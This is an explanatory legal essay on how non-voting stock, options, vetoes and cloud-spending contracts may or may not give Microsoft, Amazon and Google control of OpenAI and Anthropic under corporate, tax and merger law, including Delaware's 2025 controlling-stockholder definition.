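# When contractual rights amount to control of an AI company

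## What control is, and which rights may confer it

Control of a company is the power to decide what it does, including what it makes, who runs it, and how it spends its money. That power usually comes with shares. An investor who buys most of a company's shares gets most of the votes, picks the directors, and through them decides what the company does.

The largest investments in artificial intelligence have mostly not followed that pattern. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of about $24 billion across these three partnerships. In return, the investors received non-voting shares, claims on revenue, rights to be consulted and contracts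 that commit the developers to buy their cloud services. Whether such rights can add up to control is unsettled in corporate, tax and competition law, and the answer for the same deal may differ between them.

### Shares, votes and directors

The standard model of control comes from Delaware, where many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, stockholders elect directors once a year, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. Someone who holds 501 of a company's 1,000 shares can therefore fill every seat on the board, even if all the other stockholders vote against them.

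The directors then manage the company, or oversee the executives who do. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* gives this power to the board, and Delaware courts treat it as a cardinal rule that directors, not stockholders, run the business. A stockholder with 90% of the votes cannot order the chief executive to cancel a product, but can replace the directors to whom the chief executive answers, because holders of a majority of the votes may ordinarily remove any director, or the whole board, without cause. (Where directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause unless the charter waives this requirement.) Stockholders also vote on fundamental changes such as mergers and charter amendments, according to Open Casebook's *The Basic Corporate Law Problem & Solutions*.

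A charter can alter nearly every link in this chain. It may let one class of stock elect some of the directors by itself, or give one director more votes than another. It may also separate voting power from ownership. For example, if founders hold 100,000 shares with ten votes each and outside investors hold 900,000 shares with one vote each, the founders own a tenth of the company but cast about 53% of the votes. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* also permits non-voting stock, whose holder can own most of a company's value without being able to elect any directors.

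### Rights that stop short of votes

Non-voting stock is still equity, so its holder owns part of the company, and the holding gains or loses value as the company does. Many of the rights in AI deals are contractual promises rather than equity, and an investor may hold them without owning any shares. The table gives the main ones, each with an invented example.

| Right | What its holder may do | Example |
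|---|---|---|
| Option (a warrant works the same way) | Acquire shares later on agreed terms, with no duty to do so | An investor may buy a million new shares at $50 each at any time before 2030 |
| Convertible note | Exchange a debt for shares at a price set in advance | A lender of $1 billion may take 20 million shares in place of repayment |
| Veto, or consent right | Refuse a listed step, which the company then may not take | A company may not adopt its annual budget until an investor agrees |
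| Redemption right | Make the company buy back shares or return an investment | After three years a fund may hand back its shares for the price it paid |
| Conditional funding | Pay money, or leave it in place, only if the company does something by a set date | An investor pays the second half of $2 billion only if a data centre opens by December |
| Right of first refusal | Take a deal that the company is about to make with someone else, on matching terms | A cloud provider may supply any new computing capacity if it matches the best outside offer |
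| Board observer | Send someone to board meetings who has no vote | An executive of the investor reads the board's papers and joins its discussions |

Some of these rights can be either attached to stock or granted by contract. A company may write a redemption right into its charter as a feature of a class of stock, or grant it in a loan agreement to a lender who never owns stock. The Delaware Code allows stock that the company must buy back when the holder asks, so long as some shares with full voting rights remain afterwards, and it allows options with no expiry date. Vetoes can also be in either a charter or a separate contract. The difference matters because some rules count only the rights a person holds as a stockholder, while others also count contractual rights.

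The rights also affect a company in different ways. Options and convertible notes can give their holder votes later. A veto lets its holder block decisions now, but not make them. Redemption rights and conditional funding leave the company formally free to decide, but attach a financial cost to some decisions. A right of first refusal narrows the company's choice of partners, and an observer gets information and a chance to persuade. According to *Open and shut?*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, Microsoft has held both of the last two rights at OpenAI. It gained the right to appoint an observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, and in January 2025 it exchanged part of its exclusivity over OpenAI's compute (the specialised computing capacity needed to train and run AI models) for a right of first refusal.

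Lawyers also distinguish vetoes by subject. Investor-protection vetoes guard the value of an investment. Examples are a veto over winding up the company or over issuing senior shares, whose holders would be paid before the investor. A veto over the budget or the choice of chief executive affects how the business is run. The Chambers guide for practitioners, *Merger Control 2026*, makes the same distinction and states that investor-protection vetoes would not normally confer control without other factors.

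### Legal, factual and negative control

Legal control, also called *de jure* control, comes from holding a majority of the votes or the right to appoint a majority of the board. It is the easiest kind to establish because the charter and the list of stockholders usually show who has it. Under the European Commission's guidance on which deals fall under EU merger law, *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), a majority of the capital without a majority of the votes does not normally confer control, but a minority stake with the right to appoint more than half the board does.

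Factual control, or *de facto* control, is the ability to determine a company's policy in practice without holding a majority of the votes. The textbook cause is low attendance at shareholder meetings. If one holder has 40% of the votes and only 70% of all votes are cast at the annual meeting, that holder casts 57% of them and can win every election. To judge whether this is likely, the European Commission looks at past attendance, how widely the other shares are scattered, and whether the other large holders have ties to the biggest one. According to Groza and Oudin's *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships*, French corporate law presumes control when the biggest shareholder has at least 40% of the votes.

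Dependence on a supplier or a lender can also create factual control, though the European Commission calls this exceptional and expects some structural link, such as a shareholding, to accompany the commercial one. The line between dependence and control is hard to draw because a company can depend heavily on a supplier and still make its own decisions.

Negative control is the power to block strategic decisions without the power to impose them. Suppose a company's charter requires 75% of the votes to approve a business plan. A stockholder with 30% can block any plan but cannot pass one alone. If nobody else can block, the European Commission treats that stockholder as having sole control, reasoning that the power to cause a deadlock is itself a decisive influence. If two stockholders can each block, they have joint control, because they must agree before the company can adopt a plan. Delaware's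 statutory definition of a controlling stockholder does not include a power only to block, which is one reason the same contract can count as control under EU merger law but as an ordinary commercial term under Delaware corporate law.

In EU merger law, the test for control is decisive influence, the possibility of determining a company's strategic commercial behaviour, alone or jointly. The European Commission must show that this possibility is effective, but not that anyone has used the influence or means to. The UK threshold is lower. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy materially without determining it, followed by factual control and legal control. According to Macfarlanes, the CMA acknowledges in its guidance that there is no clear line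 between material influence and factual control, and an investor's expertise in the industry can be evidence of either. The law firm Weil thinks the AI partnerships give the CMA an opportunity to consider how far contracts, as opposed to minority shareholdings, can confer material influence.

### What follows from a finding of control

In corporate law, someone with enough power over a Delaware company to count as its controlling stockholder owes the company and its other stockholders a duty of loyalty, and may have to pay damages for using that power to benefit at their expense. For example, when a company buys ten years of compute at a high price from an outside cloud provider, the price is a matter for the company's board. But if the provider is a controlling stockholder, the other stockholders can challenge the contract in court. For most such deals, the Delaware Code gives the provider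 any one of three defences: approval by a committee of at least two disinterested directors with power to refuse the deal, approval by a majority of the votes that disinterested stockholders cast, or proof that the deal was fair.

Tax authorities ask about control for other reasons. Depending on the country, control can determine whether one company may set another's losses against its own profits, and whether the authorities treat the two as related parties and so examine the prices at which they trade. These rules need not define control as merger law does. The European Commission warns that the term may have a different meaning in taxation, banking supervision, air transport or the media.

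In competition law, whether a regulator can review a deal often depends on control. EU merger rules apply to a deal of any size only if it brings a lasting change of control and the companies' turnover passes certain thresholds. The acquirer must then notify the deal, even if it has gained only sole negative control. In the UK, the investor must reach a level of control that it did not have before. The CMA closed its fifteen-month inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI on this ground in March 2025, without ruling on whether the partnership harmed competition. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, too long ago to investigate, and had not since gained factual control.

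US merger authorities need not find that anyone gained control, as Groza and Oudin point out. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, covers any acquisition of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition. There must still be an acquisition, but courts have read "assets" broadly enough to include an exclusive licence to distribute a television series.

### An invented case

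Real deals bundle so many terms that it is hard to see what any one of them does, so this section uses a simpler example. Suppose a cloud company, the investor, pays $5 billion to an AI developer, the lab. The investor receives no shares, votes or board seats. It receives an option to buy, at any time and at an agreed price, new shares that would carry 60% of the votes. It also receives a veto over the lab's annual budget and a right to demand its $5 billion back in two years. The lab's founders and employees hold all the existing shares, each with one vote, and elect the whole board.

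For the option to give the investor 60% of the votes, the lab would have to issue 150 new shares for every 100 that exist now. The founders' and employees' combined share of the votes would fall from 100% to 40%, and the investor could then remove every director, provided that the directors' terms are not staggered. The investor cannot remove any directors until it pays for the shares and receives them.

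An investor with a budget veto cannot write the budget, but it can keep refusing budgets until it sees one it likes, while the lab still has to pay for salaries and chips. How much power this gives the investor depends on what happens in a deadlock. If the contract lets last year's budget roll over, the veto puts little pressure on a lab that wants to keep its spending flat, but a great deal on one that needs to double its spending on compute every year.

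The repayment right can affect the lab's decisions even if the investor never uses it. If the lab has spent the $5 billion, its directors must raise the same sum elsewhere within two years or persuade the investor to wait. They will probably keep that in mind whenever they consider something the investor dislikes. A lab with large revenues or other willing lenders could repay the investor and escape this pressure.

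There are roughly three views on an investor like this. One is that control means votes and board seats, so the investor does not control the lab until it exercises the option. Another is that control means power over a company's strategy, whatever legal form that power takes, so the investor's three rights all count today and should be weighed together. The third is that the authorities should be able to review the deal for its effects on competition without having to decide whether the investor controls the lab.

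## What big technology companies hold in OpenAI and Anthropic

No investor in OpenAI or Anthropic holds exactly the rights in that example. Microsoft's rights in OpenAI have included a share of profits, an exclusive licence and a cloud contract, and the two companies have rewritten the terms several times since 2019. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes. Anthropic has promised to spend over $100 billion on each company's cloud.

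### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of what they had put in, and any profit above that went to the non-profit. If the multiple had been ten, a $1 billion investment could have returned at most $10 billion.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The fullest public account of their agreements is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), although the CMA withheld many sums and clauses at the companies' request. The companies signed one contract on the investment and another on developing and selling technology together. Microsoft alone was responsible for bringing the resulting technology to market. It could also appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but never did. That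 director could have read the board's papers and voted, but could not have outvoted the others.

Microsoft invested again in March 2021. The CMA withheld the amount, but it must have been about $2 billion, because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in total by January 2023, including $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023. New versions replaced both contracts. Microsoft kept its right to appoint a director, and OpenAI gained some rights to commercialise technology itself.

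Microsoft's $10 billion investment came in January 2023, with a third version of the contracts. The technology agreement was to last about eight years. Microsoft no longer had a right to appoint a director, and its voting and consent rights as an investor were mainly the kind that protect a financial stake. A company wholly owned by the non-profit remained in charge of OpenAI's strategy, management and daily operations. The CMA mentions another right Microsoft had under the investment agreement but withheld its content.

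Under the compute terms, Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI had to buy them. OpenAI also had to get its other computing capacity from Microsoft and host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, including the application programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. A firm that built a product on the API therefore relied on Microsoft's data centres, even if it ran everything else on Amazon's.

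Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI kept identical rights for itself but could not give them to a third company. The licence excluded certain technology, including anything relating to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. Each company paid the other a share of its revenue from selling the technology. OpenAI still decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. Senior people at the two companies had regular contact.

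### Looser terms from 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft, which had by then invested $13 billion, learned of this less than an hour before the public announcement. It offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join him, and most of the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI announced Altman's return four days after his dismissal. Microsoft gained the right to a board observer in December.

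OpenAI then found other sources of money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including SoftBank, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks. Microsoft also invested in the round. FTC staff, relying on press reports, put Microsoft's contribution at $750 million, which would bring its total investment to $13.75 billion.

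In January 2025, a right of first refusal replaced Microsoft's exclusivity over additional computing capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. The API stayed exclusive to Azure. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build capacity with other companies, mainly for research and for training models. This made possible the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres in the United States. At the same time, OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy capacity on Azure.

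In October 2025, with Microsoft's consent, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. Ordinary stock replaced the capped returns. Microsoft held about 27% of the company, counting shares that OpenAI had yet to issue. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft's larger stake gave it no board seats, because the Foundation appoints the directors. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft extended its licence to 2032 and gave up its right of first refusal over new computing capacity, but the API remained exclusive to Azure.

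Most of the remaining exclusivity ended on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI may now license them to other companies and offer all its products, including the API, on any cloud. The products will still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support the features they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap.

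Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI. It held 27% in October 2025, but any shares OpenAI has issued since then will have reduced that percentage unless Microsoft bought a proportionate share of them.

### How Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic

Google and Amazon both made large investments in Anthropic in 2023. By January 2025 Google had invested $2.55 billion and Amazon $8 billion, according to FTC staff. In 2026 Amazon added $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Google committed up to $40 billion that April, and Fortune (2026) reported that it would pay $10 billion immediately and the rest only if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

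Published totals for Amazon's investment in Anthropic differ. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* gives $13 billion, with up to $20 billion still to come, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come. Both add up to $33 billion, and Amazon's remaining money comes in instalments of $5 billion, so one count probably includes an instalment that the other leaves out.

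Anthropic had to disclose its main owners when it prepared an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Its draft prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, describes two main classes of stock with the same claim on the company's value. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, and their holders are mostly what Anthropic calls strategic business partners.

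Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold a million of its Class N shares to a pension fund, for example, the fund would get a million votes that Amazon could not have cast. Class A votes have limited weight, however, because a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors.

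In an amended filing on 17 November, Anthropic estimated that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock after the IPO and Google 13.7%, all of it Class N. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, Amazon would hold 33.9% of the Class N shares and Google 31.6%. Those figures imply that Class N, which carries no ordinary vote, makes up about 43% of Anthropic's stock.

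At that point Anthropic expected to price its shares at $70 to $78. It settled on $83, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the final prospectus gives slightly lower stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. The IPO was to raise $81.3 billion. By Lichtenberg's count, Amazon has invested about $18 billion and its shares are worth about $161 billion at the IPO price, while Google has invested about $33 billion and its shares are worth about $147 billion.

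These percentages appear to be based only on existing shares. If $161 billion is 14.6% of Anthropic, the whole company is worth about $1.1 trillion, but *Fortune* put its value at $1.5 trillion. The higher figure presumably includes shares that Anthropic has not yet issued, for example to employees with stock awards and to investors who hold convertible notes.

Amazon's notes account for much of the difference. Amazon has converted only some of them, at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, and converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.6% of the company. Its contract allows conversion only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon could have waived this limit for the IPO but did not. It already owns 14.6% of the existing shares, so the 12% must be a share of a different total, probably one that includes shares not yet issued. Google's limit is just under 15%.

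Google's $33 billion includes about $10 billion that it paid for new Class N shares at the IPO price, as part of a $26 billion private placement (a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering). *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) lists the buyers as Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Nvidia also committed $10 billion, which left $6 billion for the other five. At $83 a share, the placement comes to only about 2.4% of Anthropic's stock, but many of the firms that make or rent out the chips Anthropic uses are now among its owners.

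### Cloud, resale and financing contracts

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. These commitments average about $11 billion a year to Amazon and $16.5 billion a year to Google, compared with Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The October draft prospectus gave a lower minimum for Google, $114.5 billion, and a further $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

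Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach. Unlike OpenAI's commitment, which was once exclusive, Anthropic's commitments let it use other providers. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary provider for training, but it also trains models on Google's chips, and its minimum payments to Google are larger and fall due over a shorter period.

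The three cloud companies are also Anthropic's sales channels. Many customers buy Claude through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Such sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The cloud companies also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms, which is useful to a company that sells its own models.

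The contracts behind these figures are partly public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 documents that Anthropic filed with its draft prospectus, including its financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Anthropic removed many of the commercial details, as securities rules allow for private information that is not material. The missing details include the revenue targets that Google may attach to $30 billion of its funding, the amounts of computing capacity that trigger Amazon's payments, and several prices at which notes convert into shares.

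Unlike Amazon and Google, Broadcom finances Anthropic without giving it cash. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of the quarterly fees. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to its debt instead of paying it as it falls due, so it would owe about $1.09 billion after one year on a $1 billion note at 9%.

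Other terms are public only in general form. The FTC staff found that, to varying degrees, the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the cloud companies intellectual property and data on the developers' performance and finances, and included plans to design chips together. Some agreements also let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. Because the staff combined the findings to protect confidential information, readers cannot tell from them whether, for example, Amazon or Google sees more of Anthropic's finances.

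### Why the companies chose these terms

The most obvious reason for these investments is that AI developers need far more computing capacity than they could buy from their own revenue, and cloud companies have both the capacity and the money. The CMA saw benefits in such partnerships, which can give developers access to scarce inputs and help them bring models to market sooner. A cloud company can also recover part of its investment as sales. If it invests $1 billion in a developer that must spend $800 million of it on the company's cloud, its revenue rises by $800 million even if the shares later prove worthless, though it must still pay to run the data centres. FTC staff call this circular spending and suggest that cloud companies may use it to reduce their potential losses.

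This does not explain why the investors accepted so few votes. In Anthropic's case, part of the reason may be the purpose of the trust that elects most of its directors. Anthropic says it created the trust to help balance stockholders' returns against the company's public benefit, the responsible development of AI. Giving ordinary votes to its biggest suppliers would have fit poorly with that aim. This is an inference about Class N stock, and Anthropic does not give it as a reason on the cover of its prospectus.

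Conflicts of interest also favor non-voting stock. Anthropic describes its cloud partners as investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once, and warns that it may not be able to fully anticipate or mitigate the conflicts. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models compete with Claude, so giving either company voting rights would let a competitor vote on Anthropic's affairs. Non-voting stock removes that problem at stockholder meetings, but the cloud and resale contracts remain. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into the partnerships when she chaired the agency, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

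OpenAI's reasons for loosening its ties with Microsoft are easier to document. When it announced its restructuring plans in December 2024, it wanted to raise money on more conventional terms, which its cap on investors' returns made difficult. It told the CMA that it wanted changes that would still honour the commercial bargain Microsoft made when it first invested. In April 2026 both companies gave flexibility and certainty as their reasons for the new agreement. Under that agreement, Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI could sell through other clouds.

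Both sides may also have wanted to avoid merger review, because a smaller stake with no votes is less likely to need a regulator's approval. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that its ties to the cloud companies had attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more. That could explain why Amazon kept its 12% limit, but tax, accounting or a wish not to alarm other investors could explain it equally well.

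### The terms side by side

Amounts and percentages for Anthropic are those at its IPO in November 2026.

| Investor | Money | Equity | Votes | Board rights | Commercial contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About $13.75 billion by January 2025 | About 27% in October 2025 | From 2023 until the restructuring, mainly on investor protections; the Foundation now appoints the directors | None now; an unused right to appoint a director until 2023, and an observer from December 2023 to July 2024 | Licence through 2032, non-exclusive since April 2026; capped revenue share through 2030; OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment of October 2025 |
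| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more on conditions | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all its notes convert | None, except where the law requires | No seat and no observer | At least $110 billion of cloud spending by April 2036; fees for reselling Claude |
| Google in Anthropic | About $33 billion, including $10 billion at the IPO | 13.4% | None, except where the law requires | None through its Class N stock | At least $121.3 billion of cloud spending by July 2033; fees for reselling Claude |
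| Microsoft in Anthropic | $5 billion committed in late 2025, plus a part of the $26 billion placement | Includes Class N stock from the placement | None on its Class N stock, except where the law requires | None through its Class N stock | At least $44.9 billion of cloud spending; fees for reselling Claude |

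## The view that control means votes and board seats

If control means votes and board seats, the investor in the invented case above does not control the lab, whose own board agreed to the budget veto and the repayment terms. Lenders, landlords and large customers also put pressure on companies, and nobody thinks they govern those companies. Delaware corporate law, US merger filing rules and Canadian tax law all define control in roughly this way, although Delaware did not do so firmly until 2025.

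### Reasons for counting only votes and seats

People can obey a rule more easily if they know in advance whether it applies to them. Two lawyers who read the same company documents will usually agree on who holds the votes and who can appoint directors, but influence is much harder to measure. Suppose a cloud provider offers to lend a lab $2 billion if the lab promises not to license its models to the provider's rivals. If that promise might count as control, the provider won't know whether it does until a court rules, perhaps years later. It may charge more interest to cover the risk, or not lend, and the lab is worse off even if no court would have found control.

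A contract partner is also entitled to pursue its own interest. A controlling stockholder owes a duty of loyalty because directors may favour someone who can dismiss them. A cloud provider that raises its prices when a contract comes up for renewal cannot dismiss the directors, and everyone expects it to bargain for itself. If it owed the lab's stockholders a duty of loyalty, the lab could take the provider's money and then sue it for enforcing the terms.

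Finally, a company that can break a contract and pay damages still governs itself. Suppose a lab has agreed to buy $1 billion of compute a year for five years, and the provider makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar. If the lab walks away at the start, it would ordinarily owe about $1.5 billion in lost profit, less whatever the provider earns by renting the capacity to someone else. That is expensive, but the lab's board can decide whether leaving is worth the money. The board can't pay to ignore a majority stockholder, because the stockholder can replace the directors.

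This argument from breach is weaker when the veto is in the charter, because the Delaware Code preserves everyone's right to ask a court to undo an act that did not comply with the charter. A company that ignores such a veto may therefore lose the transaction. The argument also assumes that the company can afford the damages.

### *Kahn v. Lynch* and the minority stockholder

Delaware's courts never fully adopted this view. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a stockholder is controlling if it owns more than 50% of the votes, or if it owns less but exercises control over the company's business affairs. Alcatel, a French telecommunications group, owned 43.3% of Lynch and had five of its eleven board seats. When the board discussed whether to renew the contracts of Lynch's managers, one of Alcatel's directors said the others had to do what a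 43% owner told them, and the independent directors gave way. The court accepted that Alcatel controlled Lynch.

Lower courts then read the second half of the test narrowly. Chancellor Bouchard surveyed their decisions in 2014, in *In re KKR Financial Holdings LLC Shareholder Litigation*, and found that a minority holder counted as a controller only if it had so much voting and managerial power that it was in practice in the same position as a majority holder, and directors had to fear retribution if they refused it. Contract rights alone did not usually meet that standard. In the *Superior Vision* case (2006), the insurer ReliaStar held 44% of a company's stock and had a contractual right that in effect let it block dividends. The court concluded that earlier courts had focused on control of the board, and that ReliaStar did not become a controller merely by using its contract for its own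 purposes.

The same court had reached the opposite result two months earlier, in a suit against Cox and Comcast. The two cable companies together held 17.1% of At Home, an internet provider, and could veto its board's actions. The judge let the claim go forward because the vetoes could stop the board from acting at all.

### A company run under contract

*KKR Financial* raised the question of whether a contract could give a firm control of a company when the firm owned almost none of its stock. The company, KKR Financial Holdings, began as a finance company that KKR, a private equity firm, set up in 2004 and took public in 2005. Its main asset was debt that had helped to pay for KKR's own buyouts, and it had no employees or premises of its own. KKR owned less than 1% of the shares, but under a management agreement a KKR affiliate chose the company's investments, arranged its financing and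 supplied its executives, subject to the supervision of a board that the stockholders elected every year.

If the company ended the agreement without cause, it owed KKR four times the average yearly fee of the previous two years. It had paid $60.5 million in 2011 and $65.8 million in 2012, an average of $63.15 million, so leaving at the end of 2012 would have cost about $252.6 million, more than the roughly $221.9 million the company had in cash.

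In October 2013 KKR proposed to buy the company but refused to reduce the exit fee. KKR also refused a request for cash from a committee of six directors, though it raised its offer in stages from 0.46 to 0.51 of a KKR unit per share. The final price was 35% above the market price and valued the deal at about $2.6 billion. The stockholders approved the deal in April 2014, with a majority of the shares not held by KKR and its affiliates voted in favor.

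Several stockholders sued, arguing that KKR was a controlling stockholder because of the management agreement. If they were right, the defendants would have to prove that price and process were entirely fair. Otherwise the court would apply the business judgment rule, under which judges defer to the decisions of a properly functioning board.

Bouchard dismissed the case. He accepted that KKR's affiliate ran the daily business and that the agreement made the company unattractive to any other buyer. But he thought the question was whether KKR controlled the board when the board considered the merger. KKR had less than 1% of the votes, so it could not remove directors who turned the merger down. It also had no contractual right to appoint directors, dictate or veto the board's actions, or keep the board from hiring advisers. He added that every contract limits a company's freedom to some degree,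 and that the stockholders had known about this one when they bought their shares.

The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision a year later in *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015). Chief Justice Strine explained that courts had looked for potent voting power combined with management control before finding a minority holder to be a controller. KKR managed the company but lacked that voting power.

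The ruling is a little narrower than it looks. KKR Financial Holdings was a limited liability company, and Strine noted that such companies have more freedom than corporations to set terms by contract. The court applied corporate law only because both sides had argued the case that way. Bouchard also gave weight to the rights KKR lacked, so he might have found that a manager with a veto over the board's decisions did have control.

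Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with the view that Microsoft's contracts made it OpenAI's controlling stockholder in 2023. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for compute, but it had its own staff and chose its own research, while KKR Financial Holdings could not have made an investment without KKR's staff. However, the CMA withheld one right under the 2023 investment agreement from its public decision. If that right gave Microsoft a say over the board, the comparison would fail.

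### Delaware's definition of 2025

Until 2025 Delaware had no statutory definition of a controlling stockholder for these purposes. According to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025), the old section 144 provided only that a contract was not void merely because a director or officer with a personal interest in it had taken part in the board's approval. The governor signed a new version on 25 March 2025. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes it as an effort to restore predictability after *In re Match Group* and similar decisions, which had subjected more deals with controlling stockholders to fairness review.

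The Delaware Code now recognises three ways to be a controlling stockholder, and it counts a person's affiliates and associates together with that person. The simplest is to hold a majority of the votes in the election of directors. Holding a majority of the votes for directors who together have a majority on the board is also enough. For example, if one class of stock elects four of seven directors, someone who owns 51% of that class qualifies, even if the class makes up only a tenth of the company's stock.

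A person can also qualify by having a right, "by contract or otherwise", to have its own nominees elected as a majority of the board. This is the one place in the definition where a contract can be enough without any votes. A lender whose loan agreement lets it name five of a company's nine directors meets this test, but a lender that can name only four does not. The definition covers "any person", so on its wording the lender need not own any shares.

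The third way to be a controller replaces the second half of the *Kahn v. Lynch* test. The holder must have at least a third of the voting power and the power to exercise managerial authority over the company's business and affairs, and together these must give it power equivalent to a majority holder's. A founder with 35% of the votes who is also chief executive might qualify. A passive fund with 45% does not, and neither does a manager with 30%. People who act together under an agreement can count as a single controller, but courts may not treat anyone outside the three categories as one.

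The table applies the one-third threshold to the holders in the earlier cases. These include *Zhongpin*, which Bloomberg BNA (2015) describes as resting on perhaps the most aggressive earlier finding of minority control. "Plausible" means that the judge let the claim proceed without deciding it.

| Case | Stake | Other power | Finding on control | At least a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) | 43.3% | Five of eleven directors, to whom the others deferred | Yes | Yes |
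| *Cysive* (2003) | 35% | Founder, chairman and chief executive | Yes | Yes |
| *Cox* (2006) | 17.1%, held by two companies | Vetoes over the board's actions | Plausible | No |
| *Superior Vision* (2006) | 44% | Contractual right to block dividends | No | Yes |
| *Morton's* (2013) | 27.7% | Two of ten directors | No | No |
| *KKR Financial* (2014) | Under 1% | Ran the daily business under contract | No | No |
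| *Zhongpin* (2014) | 17% | Founder, chairman and chief executive | Plausible | No |

The threshold therefore changes the answer in *Cox* and *Zhongpin*, the two cases in which holders of about 17% could count as controllers because of their other powers.

Under this definition, the big investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are not controlling stockholders. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was less than a third of the votes even if every share carried one, while the OpenAI Foundation appears to qualify because it appoints the directors. Amazon and Google, with their Class N shares, have far less than a third of the votes in Anthropic, and the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board is more likely to be the controller. An Anthropic stockholder who thinks the company pays Amazon too much for compute cannot sue Amazon as a controlling stockholder.

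The new section soon faced a constitutional challenge. Thomas Rutledge owned stock in Clearway Energy, Inc., which had bought an asset connected with an Idaho wind project from its own majority stockholder. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*, the parties priced the asset at $107 million and closed the deal at $117 million, without a separate vote of the public stockholders. Rutledge alleged that the price was unfair. He argued that the statute took away powers that the state constitution guarantees to the Court of Chancery and wiped out claims that had already arisen. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* explains that the statute also applies to past deals, unless a lawsuit about them was pending or finished by 17 February 2025.

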